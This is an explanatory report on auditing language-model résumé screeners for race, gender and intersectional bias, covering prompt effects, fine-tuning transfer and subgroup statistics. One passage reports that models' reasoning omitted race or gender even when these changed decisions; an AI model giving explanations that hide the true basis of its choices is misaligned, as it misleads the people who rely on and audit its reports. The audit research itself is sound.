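Most audits use a short, generic prompt, while an employer's prompt is likely to describe the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this matters in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With nothing else added, the gaps in interview rates were small, under 2 percentage points in the four open models.

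The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

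The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test instead.

Part of the effect of selectivity may be simple arithmetic. Suppose that the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's are lower by a tenth of a standard deviation. The tool's preference never changes in this table, only the cut-off:

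| Favoured group advanced | Other group advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.9% | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.78 |

A prompt that leads a model to accept nearly every applicant hides any preference the model has. In Chen and Xiao's study, most of the models shortlisted every applicant, which left no disparity to measure. An audit should therefore select about the same share of applicants as the employer does. Selectivity does not explain why adding text from a careers page to the prompt should affect the disparity, and Karvonen and Marks found no rule for predicting which additions increase it.

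As in Arcuschin and colleagues' study, the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and Karvonen and Marks found no mention of either in its reasoning about them.

They had more success changing the models' internal activity. They averaged this activity over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. The texts came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the models seem to use the same representation of race in different tasks.

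The representation is in the model before any employer writes a prompt, which is a point in favour of transfer. But it was also there when the prompt was short and the gap was close to zero. To predict a tool's behaviour, an auditor needs to know how much the representation affects the decision under that tool's prompt, which a stereotype score does not measure. Employers that use a commercial assistant over the internet cannot apply the remedy, because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

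### Names and other clues

An employer might hope to avoid this by removing names before the model sees the résumé. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label went to the man, the gender gap disappeared. This was to be expected, because language models had written the CVs under instructions to leave out any sign of gender, so without the names the assistants had no gender cues to respond to.

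Real résumés contain more clues to a candidate's background than Chen and Xiao's, which had no names and all listed English as the only language. The nine models could still identify the intended background from descriptions of activities and interests about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models. An auditor who used only explicit clues would therefore have concluded that all the models were equally good at identifying backgrounds.

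A model can guess an applicant's background without acting on it. When the models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, the minority versions differed from the Anglo ones by less than 0.13 points. Karvonen and Marks did find an effect on decisions when they added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. With Meta's description in the prompt, open models favoured Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

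*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) also reports that newer models show less bias over explicit gender and race but still show significant bias over educational background.

Gendered wording can affect a model's salary estimate more than the candidate's name does. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the male versions of the résumés had a man's name and pronouns and also typically masculine descriptions, such as "decisive", while the female versions had words like "empathetic". To separate the two effects, the researchers mixed these names and descriptions on 300 résumés. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all four models they could still test, whether the model was given the role of a recruiter or a senior HR expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the senior HR expert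 role.

Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries about 1% higher for masculine wording, but the name and pronouns had no significant effect, so an auditor who only swapped names would have cleared the model. If women describe themselves in warmer terms than men when they apply for a job, they would still get lower estimates, much as with the employer that deducts points for gaps in employment. Whether women do describe themselves this way is uncertain, because a language model supplied most of the wording and nobody checked it against real applications.

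An auditor of a prompted tool also needs to compare the effect of changing an applicant's identity with the effect of unrelated edits. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models which retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. If moving a comma changes an applicant's rank as much as changing the name does, the tool is unreliable for everyone, and the auditor has not yet shown that it treats one group worse.

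## What changes when the vendor or employer fine-tunes the model?

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. To build a résumé classifier, a vendor usually adds a small layer that turns the base model's internal representation of a résumé into a label such as "advance" or "reject". The vendor then runs past résumés through the system and adjusts the weights of both the base model and the new layer until the output mostly matches the labels on those résumés. The finished tool is therefore a different model from the base model that an auditor can download.

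Fine-tuning can weaken an association in the base model or leave it largely intact. It can also add a bias that the base model did not have.

### Learning from past decisions

**Example – a recruiter who marks women down**

A recruiter rates applicants from 0 to 100 and gives every woman 5 points less than an equally qualified man. A vendor fine-tunes a model on these ratings.

If the résumés contain no clue to anyone's sex, the model cannot learn which applicants the recruiter marked down. With equal numbers of men and women, its scores will be about 2.5 points too low for everyone, and nobody's rank will change.

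But suppose some of the women mention that they play for a women's football team. The model can learn to deduct points for the team, and those women will then score lower than equally qualified men, while women who don't mention it will score the same as the men.

All of the bias in this example comes from the recruiter, not from the base model's stereotypes. Pretraining could still make the bias worse indirectly. A model with more world knowledge is better at inferring an applicant's background from clues, as Chen and Xiao's models did from activities and interests, so it can copy a biased recruiter more closely.

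Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, set up a similar experiment with 24,000 synthetic applicants, each with a short biography and a list of qualifications. One set of scores depended only on the qualifications and the type of job, and another also contained a gender bias. The researchers trained résumé scorers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two small older models, to study how the scorers learn such a bias. They report that the scorers did not reproduce the bias after gender information was removed, either by deleting words that revealed gender from the biographies or by training the model to discard the information internally.

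A real employer has no second, unbiased set of scores to check against. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Amazon's recruiting tool learned its bias against women from historical data.

### Early comparisons

If stereotypes in the general model caused bias in the applications built on it, models with higher stereotype scores should produce more biased applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Their stereotype score was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word *w*, a set of words *A* about careers and a set *B* about family, it starts from

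*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *A*) − average cos(*w*, *B*).

WEAT adds up *s* over a list of male words and subtracts the total for a list of female words. The result is high if the male words are closer to career words and the female words are closer to family words.

The researchers raised and lowered the stereotype scores of their embeddings, then trained an application on each version. Some applications worked out whom a pronoun refers to and others detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the stereotype score and the application's bias had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

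The researchers kept the embeddings frozen while training the applications, so training could not have overwritten the stereotypes that the score measured. The score was still a poor guide to how the applications behaved.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, made the comparison with 19 newer models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They checked whether models that scored as more biased on a stereotype measure also treated groups more unevenly in an application. Few of the correlations were significantly positive. The correlation between a model's score on StereoSet and the stereotypes in the text it generated was −0.32 for gender and −0.18 for race, neither significant.

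One reason was that the metrics measured different things. One score used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the applications dealt with toxic language. When the researchers switched to toxic and non-toxic words, the score's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender.

The models generated that text without any fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned each model for two tasks that involved detecting toxic or hateful comments. On those tasks, the improved score's correlations for gender were only 0.04 and 0.17, well below the roughly 0.46 needed for statistical significance with 19 models. So for gender, a well-matched score was a good guide to what a model wrote but hardly predicted how it behaved as a fine-tuned classifier. The contrast was much weaker for race and religion.

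### Changing the base model to see what happens

A correlation, high or low, doesn't show whether the base model causes the bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the base model and measured the effect after fine-tuning. They were testing what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning.

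They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from online biographies. The dataset contained more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The researchers used a version without pronouns, so the classifier had to rely on the rest of the text, which still contained clues such as "mother". For each occupation, they calculated the true-positive rate, which is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises, and compared the rates for the two pronouns that the biographies had originally used:

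ratio = (share of she/her members recognised) / (share of he/him members recognised).

The classifier recognised he/him surgeons 1.3 times as often as she/her surgeons, so the rate for women was about 0.77 times the rate for men. A recruiter who used it to search the web for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

The upstream measure was a template audit of RoBERTa before fine-tuning. The templates included "[pronoun] works as a [occupation]" and "[pronoun] applied for the position of [occupation]". The score was

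pronoun score = log(*p*_she / π_she) − log(*p*_he / π_he),

where *p* is the probability of the pronoun's sentence with the occupation in it and π is the same probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π allows for the possibility that the model simply writes "he" more often. A positive score means that the occupation favours "she", and a negative one that it favours "he".

The researchers then altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it. They replaced all its weights with random ones, so that it had no pretraining. They added random noise to its word embeddings, and they applied a debiasing algorithm at up to 50 times its normal strength. The table compares each altered version's pattern across occupations with ordinary RoBERTa's. A value of 1 would mean the two patterns were the same.

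| Change before fine-tuning | Correlation of pronoun scores | Correlation of true-positive ratios |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Debiasing at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A model without pretraining has not been trained on any text about surgeons or nurses, so its pronoun scores were unrelated to RoBERTa's. After fine-tuning on the biographies, it still disadvantaged women in nearly the same occupations as RoBERTa did. Uniform noise changed the pronoun scores least and the pattern after fine-tuning most, the opposite of what the transfer hypothesis would suggest.

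This is strong evidence that the biographies alone were enough to produce the pattern. It doesn't prove that pretraining contributed nothing to the pattern in the ordinary RoBERTa, because if a model can learn the same thing from two sources, removing one will change little.

### Two datasets from the same culture

Without any changes to the model, the pronoun scores and the true-positive ratios had a correlation of 0.43 across the 28 occupations. An auditor could reasonably take this as a sign of transfer, but the two measures could also rise and fall together without either affecting the other. RoBERTa's pretraining text and the biographies both came largely from the web and reflect the same culture, so nurses, for example, are more often "she" in both.

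Steed and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a regression:

log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (pronoun score) + β₂ · (share of she/her biographies) + adjustments for the template and the version of the model.

Across all the pretrained versions, the coefficient on the pronoun score (β₁) was −0.018 and the coefficient on the share of she/her biographies (β₂) was 0.633. Debiasing had cut the pronoun score for nurses by 0.3, and a cut of that size was associated with a change of e^(0.018 × 0.3) − 1 ≈ 0.5% in the true-positive ratio. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of she/her biographies was associated with a change of e^(0.633 × 0.1) − 1 ≈ 6.5%.

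The pronoun score's small effect runs opposite to what the transfer hypothesis predicts, since a weaker link between "she" and an occupation went with a slightly higher ratio for women. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the coefficient is tiny and the pronoun score overlaps with the other predictor, the share of she/her biographies. In the unmodified RoBERTa, a regression on the pronoun score without that share explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share raised this to 50%.

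**Example – two hospitals**

A template audit finds that a base model links surgeons with men. Two hospitals fine-tune this model on their own past hires. At one hospital most of the surgeons were men, and at the other most were women.

Both hospitals get the same warning from the audit. If their tools behave like the classifier of biographies, each tool's behavior will mostly reflect its own hospital's data. The warning will then look correct at the first hospital, but only because that hospital's data resembles the text the base model was trained on.

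### Balancing the data does not fix it

If the share of she/her biographies caused the gaps, making the shares equal should close them. Steed and colleagues tested this by discarding surplus biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation. The pretrained model's gaps hardly changed, and the new gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

So the share of she/her biographies predicts the gaps without being their direct cause. Removing some of the male surgeons' biographies does not change the wording of the others, and the classifier can still learn from whatever differs between the men's and the women's. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), which tested BERT, balancing the pronouns again failed, but removing the 75 common words that BERT placed closest to "he" and "she" reduced the gap in every occupation. A vendor's assurance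 that its training data contained equal numbers of men and women is therefore weak evidence that its tool treats them equally.

Pretraining mattered more in another of Steed and colleagues' experiments, in which RoBERTa learned to detect toxic comments. The classifier wrongly flagged many harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay people. When the researchers removed every comment mentioning these groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept its old pattern of false alarms, with a correlation of 0.93. A model without pretraining lost the pattern, with a correlation of 0.09. The pretrained model also classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which the researchers suspect it had learned from insults on the web.

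An employer's data could easily have a similar gap. If hardly any past applicants mentioned a disability, or came from a certain country, the model learns little about them from the labels and may rely on what it learned in pretraining. A template audit could therefore be more informative about such groups than about men and women, who appear in every employer's files. This is a guess about hiring based on an experiment on rude comments.

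### When the base model's properties persist

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) found that some debiasing survives later fine-tuning. The researchers first trained RoBERTa on one task while discouraging a bias, for example by penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim" to detect hate speech. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on new data without further debiasing. The table gives the remaining bias, so lower is better. The last row uses a different scale from the other two.

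| Second task | No first task | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, new examples from the same dataset | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Hate speech, different dataset | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Working out pronouns (gender bias) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Debiasing helped a good deal when the second task used the same kind of data. With a different dataset, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and debiasing added no more than the variation between runs. For gender, first training the model to recognise occupations from biographies increased its bias on the pronoun task, and debiasing undid only part of the increase.

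These results conflict with Steed and colleagues' less than they appear to, because the two studies changed the model in different ways. Jin and colleagues taught it a new way of doing a task and then gave it a similar task, whereas Steed and colleagues mostly altered its word embeddings. Jin and colleagues also warn that starting from a debiased model does not guarantee that the finished system will be unbiased, so the finished system still needs its own test.

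The best evidence that a template audit can predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from research on summarisation. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took short biographies from Wikipedia and replaced the person's name with one from another country. When they changed a French sprinter's name to Naoki Tsukahara, a fine-tuned version of the model BART generated a summary stating that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan", which was not in the biography.

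After fine-tuning, BART wrongly inserted a country in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names and under 4% with African names or names from the Americas. The researchers also gave the model, before fine-tuning, the template "[Name] is a citizen of ..." and counted how often it chose the expected country. The countries it guessed best tended to be the ones the fine-tuned model wrongly inserted most often, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. In versions of BART fine-tuned on two cleaner sets of news articles, the correlation was above 0.9.

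However, the template audit did not predict how often the mistakes would occur. PEGASUS, another model, had a similar correlation but made the mistake in only 4.6% of summaries with Asian names, because it mostly copied phrases from the text. Training only an adapter, a small set of added weights, roughly halved BART's overall error rate, but the differences between nationalities kept the same pattern.

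The association likely persisted here for two reasons. The template and the mistake involved the same link, between a name and a country. Also, nothing suggests that BART learned a different link from the news articles, whereas the biographies in Steed and colleagues' study contained their own strong pattern of gender and occupation. If this is right, an auditor should expect more transfer where the employer's data contain little information about an association than where they contain a lot. Nobody seems to have tested this on hiring data.

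The finding applies fairly directly to recruitment, since some recruiters read a model's summary of a CV instead of the CV. An invented nationality in the summary could matter to an employer that worries about work permits.

### A 2026 audit of embedding models

Fine-tuning an embedding model changes which résumés lie close to a job description. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compares two fine-tuning methods. One trains the model to separate relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones. The other, knowledge distillation, trains it to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad but did not use its data or production models.

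Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, treating lower similarity as more bias. The average was 0.776 for the model E5-Base and 0.764 after the relevance training, a difference that was not significant. After distillation it was 0.599, and similarity had fallen in all 28 professions.

The drop is weaker evidence of gender bias than it appears. Distillation may have spread all the biographies further apart, including those of two men in the same profession, and the measure would count this as gender bias. When Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the embedding space, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore relies partly on StereoSet, where the distilled model favored stereotypes about professions significantly more often than chance. This support is modest because StereoSet has known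 problems and Yadav ran 24 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The audit also did not rank any applicants, and it left out two models adapted to occupations. Its results are a good reason to ask vendors which training method they used, but not yet a reason to prefer one method.

An earlier version of the analysis treated hundreds of millions of pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs. As a result, a difference in similarity of only 0.0046 had overwhelming statistical significance. Yadav corrected this by comparing professions instead. An auditor who compares every résumé with every job can easily make the same mistake.

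### How far do these results apply to current models?

Studies that fine-tune a current generative model on real hiring decisions and measure its bias before and after are hard to find. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* comes fairly close. In it, a vendor compares its own matching model with several general language models, using applicants who had stated their race or gender. The vendor trained its model on real hiring data with safeguards against bias. But these are different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training data, and the vendor has an interest in the result.

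The version of RoBERTa that Steed and colleagues used has 125 million parameters, and current open models can have a thousand times as many. For *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT. Before fine-tuning, the larger versions had stronger gender stereotypes if they had learned from Wikipedia and were more toxic if they had learned from general web text. After fine-tuning to detect toxic comments, however, the larger versions were generally less biased. An employer that picked the smaller model for its lower stereotype score could have ended up with the more biased classifier. The largest of the four had only 110 million parameters, so the trend may not hold for larger models.

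The amount of fine-tuning data is probably a bigger difference. Steed and colleagues trained on over 300,000 biographies. With that much data, a model without any pretraining reached 80% accuracy, compared with 86% for the ordinary RoBERTa. An employer with 3,000 past applications could not train a useful screener from scratch, so its tool would have to rely much more on pretraining. Vendors adapting a large model also often train only a small set of added weights, and in Ladhak and colleagues' study the pattern of mistakes persisted after that kind of training. Both points suggest that the base model, or the assistant made from it, matters more in a current tool than it did in the biography classifier.

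Evidence from developers' own post-training suggests that simple data counts may also explain less in current models. Gadhia and colleagues looked for the source of a shift towards female characters in OLMo 3. The surplus of female words in the instruction data was only 7.7%, too small to account for the shift.

The studies of small models therefore show what can happen after fine-tuning, and they are a good reason not to treat a base model's stereotype score as a forecast of how the hiring tool will behave. They don't provide a number that applies to a current tool, because the 0.5% and the 6.5% describe RoBERTa and one set of biographies.

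### What a deployer would need to disclose

For a fine-tuned tool, the name of the base model is only a small part of what an outsider needs to know. A deployer, or the vendor on its behalf, would also have to disclose:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the vendor started from a base model or an assistant
- where the training data came from, and what the labels mean. "Good applicant" could mean that a recruiter invited the person, that a manager hired them or that they later did well in the job
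- how many applicants from each group were in the data, and what share of them had a favourable label
- what the vendor removed or rebalanced, and whether the remaining text still reveals an applicant's group
- which weights the vendor trained, and by what method
- how the model treated the same matched résumés before and after fine-tuning.

The counts of favourable labels by group would be easy to publish and often revealing. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain 1,000 men, of whom 300 have a favourable label, and 500 women, of whom 90 do. The rates are 30% and 18%, so the past decisions have an impact ratio of 0.6. The men may have been better qualified, but the ratio is a more specific warning about this tool than any base model's completion of "The woman works as a ...".

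The comparison before and after fine-tuning is the only item that directly measures how the vendor's training changed the model. It goes out of date whenever the vendor retrains the tool. If the new training data include decisions recruiters made with the tool's help, the tool also learns from its own earlier scores.

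## Can an audit speak for intersectional subgroups?

A vendor could publish its tool's selection rates for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, without revealing how the tool treats Black women. Black women are an intersectional subgroup, meaning a group defined by two or more characteristics together. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that American courts usually considered race and sex one at a time, and so tended to picture race discrimination as happening to Black men and sex discrimination as happening to white women.

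### A lawsuit against General Motors

One of Crenshaw's examples is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job.

The federal district court found no sex discrimination, because the company had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination case against the company. The court said they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". A white man's reverse-discrimination claim also combines race and sex, but Crenshaw knew of no court that had rejected one for that reason.

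Wilson and Caliskan note that the Ninth Circuit accepted in 1994 that discrimination based on race and gender together may not reduce to discrimination based on either one alone, and that in 2024 California became the first state to explicitly recognise intersectional discrimination.

### Equal totals, unequal subgroups

An auditor can repeat the court's mistake with numbers. Suppose that 100 people from each of four subgroups apply, and the tool advances the following shares:

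| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| White | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1 for both race and gender. But for Black women and for white men, it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold.

The totals hide the gap because the effect of race depends on gender. The interaction measures how much:

interaction = (Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men).

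Here it is (30 − 50) − (50 − 30) = −40 percentage points.

Effects that simply add up can still hurt a subgroup. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Being Black lowers the rate by 10 points, as does being a woman, and there is no interaction, but Black women again have an impact ratio of 0.6. An audit that compared race and gender separately would find rates of 35% and 45% in both comparisons, a ratio of 0.78. It would flag a disparity but understate how badly Black women do.

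Whether an interaction exists can also depend on whether the auditor compares ratios or differences. With rates of 40% for white men, 20% for white women, 20% for Black men and 10% for Black women, being Black halves an applicant's chances, and so does being a woman. The ratios therefore show no interaction, but the differences show one of (10 − 20) − (20 − 40) = +10 percentage points.

### Interactions in job completions

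GPT-2 had a significant interaction for Black women in about a third of the jobs that Kirk and colleagues tested, which might seem to be a warning about hiring. But each job has its own interaction, and across all jobs they have to cancel out. Every prompt's completions add up to 100%, so if one measures the interactions in percentage points and adds them up, the total is

100 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 0.

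If GPT-2 assigns Black women the job of cleaner 5 percentage points more often than the separate effects of race and gender predict, it must assign them all other jobs combined 5 points less often than predicted.

Unlike a template audit, a hiring tool can score Black women lower for every job, or higher for every job. The audit therefore cannot show whether the tool's overall interaction between race and gender is positive or negative. The audit's figure for a single job is not much better as evidence, because it comes from guesses about a person's job, not from judgements of applicants.

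### Black men in résumé matching

The résumé-matching simulation with three embedding models does measure hiring decisions for subgroups. In the full paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), the researchers put 20 names from each of four subgroups on the same résumés and compared two subgroups at a time, with one test for each combination of model and occupation. The table shows how many tests each subgroup won by a statistically significant margin.

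| Comparison | First group won | Second group won | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Black men did worst by far. The race gap also looks more consistent among men than among women, as one would expect if race and gender interacted. But the paper did not estimate that interaction or compare Black women with white men.

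These figures count tests and don't measure how large the gaps were. Wilson and Caliskan later wrote in a summary that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those of Black women. That percentage is the 4 tests out of 27, not a selection rate, so it shouldn't be used in an impact ratio.

White men may have done well partly because their names were more common. To reflect the American population, the researchers chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the overall result for race reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The comparison between Black women and Black men is more convincing because those two sets of names were already about equally common.

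The subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the overall gender result, in which men's names won 14 of 27 tests. Men's names significantly beat women's names of the same race in at most nine combinations of model and occupation, five among white names and four among Black names. The other wins must come from leads too small to be significant within one race, or from the cut-off. The researchers always selected the closest 10%, and the top tenth of a pool with all four subgroups is not the same as the top tenth of a pool with two. An auditor can avoid this discrepancy by ranking everyone together and reporting each subgroup's selection rate.

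Averaging over job descriptions may hide further disparities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the same data, notes that the paper averaged its results this way. If Black women do well in one accounting job and badly in the next, the average for accountants can look balanced even though applicants for each job face a disparity.

All three embedding models came from the same base model, Mistral-7B, so an audit of Mistral-7B would have given employers the same warning about all three. Yet GritLM was the only one that ever favoured women in the overall gender tests, and E5 was the only one that ever favoured Black applicants in the overall race tests. GritLM also favoured white women over Black women in every occupation, which neither of the others did.

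### Black women at the top

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, one at a time, from 0 to 100. They generated the résumés by drawing experience, education and skills at random from patterns in 25,000 real ones, and gave each a name that signalled one of the same four subgroups. Because the qualifications were assigned at random, the subgroups were about equally qualified on average.

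Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women scored 0.223 higher, and Black men scored 0.303 lower. The interaction is

(0.379 − 0.223) − (−0.303 − 0) ≈ +0.46 points.

If the effects had been additive, Black women would have scored 0.08 points below white men. Instead they scored highest of all.

An audit of race alone would have missed nearly all of this, because the high scores of Black women nearly offset the low scores of Black men. On average, Black applicants scored only 0.074 points lower than white applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

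The gaps are small, though they can matter near a cut-off. About 35% of the résumés scored at least 80. If 80 were the pass mark, Black women would pass 1.7 percentage points more often than white men, white women 1.4 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. These figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.91 for Black men, well above the four-fifths threshold.

The pattern held in jobs with many women and jobs with few, and when the researchers added a real job posting to the prompt. They later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), their summary, reports that all five models favoured women and that most scored Black men below white men.

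### No interaction at all

Wang and colleagues used résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability, and found no significant interaction between any two of the three. In the assistants, the interaction for Black women was −0.017 on the logarithmic scale (95% interval about −0.040 to 0.007).

That interval is narrow, so the result is good evidence that the interaction is close to zero in the average assistant. It doesn't mean that the assistants treated Black women like everyone else. The advantages for women and for Black candidates added up, and the odds that an assistant picked a Black woman over an equally qualified white man were about

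e^(0.131 + 0.093 − 0.017) ≈ 1.23.

A difference in units probably doesn't explain the disagreement with An and colleagues. Their figures for the 80-point pass mark convert to an interaction of roughly +0.075 on the logarithmic scale, which is outside the interval. The comparison is rough because passing a cut-off is different from beating a rival. The near-zero result is also an average over 20 assistants, so positive interactions in some could cancel negative ones in others.

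A second study found no interaction, but it is weaker evidence. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. Black personas gave the lowest ratings to advertisements with subtly exclusionary language, with almost no difference between men (6.78) and women (6.80). The study had only 120 ratings per subgroup, too few to detect a small interaction, and it tested who would want to apply, not whom a tool would select.

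### Task, model or signal?

The age of the models may not explain the disagreement. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and Wang and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5, but VoxDev's summary reports similar patterns in models from 2024, and Wang and colleagues also tested some from that year. GPT-3.5 itself also gives conflicting results. It favoured women in An and colleagues' scores but men in the yes-or-no decisions of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the change of task or names seems at least as likely a reason.

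*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also reports that models that favour Black applicants more tend to favour women more. This correlation does not show how the models treat Black women, because the two preferences could rise together whether or not race and gender interact.

An interaction may also arise from how résumés signal race. A stated race is equally clear for men and women, but names may signal race more clearly for one gender than the other. Suppose a model deducts 0.4 points from every applicant it classifies as Black. If it correctly classifies 90% of the Black men from their names but only half of the Black women, the average deduction is 0.36 points for the men and 0.20 for the women. An auditor would report an interaction of +0.16, even though the model applies the same deduction to every man and woman it classifies as Black.

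However, unequal recognition cannot fully explain An and colleagues' result. It could shrink a penalty against Black women, but it could not make them score higher than white women, as they did. The names may have differed in other ways, such as the age or social class they suggested.

The difference in task is just as hard to rule out as an explanation. Wang and colleagues' models chose between two candidates, An and colleagues' models scored one candidate at a time, and the embedding models ranked a whole pool. Any two of the studies differ in more than one respect. Running Wang and colleagues' résumés through the same assistants again, with names in place of the stated characteristics, would isolate the effect of the signal. Until somebody does this, an auditor should use the same task and kind of signal as the employer's tool.

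Wang and colleagues found that the effect of qualifications varied by group. Among white candidates without disabilities, an increase of one standard deviation in skills raised the log odds by about 0.19 for men and about 0.32 for women. The gap between men and women therefore depends on how skilled the applicants are, and an audit that uses only strong résumés won't measure the gap among weaker applicants.

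### Forty applicants

Kirk and colleagues generated 7,000 completions for each subgroup. If GPT-2 assigns a particular occupation in 10% of a subgroup's completions, a sample of that size measures the share to within about 0.7 percentage points. An employer can't generate more applicants in the same way, and may have only 40 who are Black women.

Suppose its tool advances 12 of the 40, and 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the most selected group. The rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. The standard way to measure the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio:

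standard error = √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/400 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.245

95% interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.245) ≈ 0.46 to 1.21.

The tool might advance Black women anywhere from less than half as often as the other group to a fifth more often. The observed ratio is below four-fifths, but the data are also consistent with equal treatment.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 applicants in the subgroup, so a larger comparison group would hardly help. If the two rates stayed the same, the employer would need about 117 subgroup applicants before the interval excluded 1. With 1,000 applicants in the comparison group, no number of subgroup applicants would be enough to show that the ratio was below 0.8, because the comparison group's rate is too uncertain to establish such a small difference.

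A plaintiff lost for the same reason in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's examples. The court did not let Tommie Moore, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. The court then observed that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected number, and found that Moore had not shown disparate impact.

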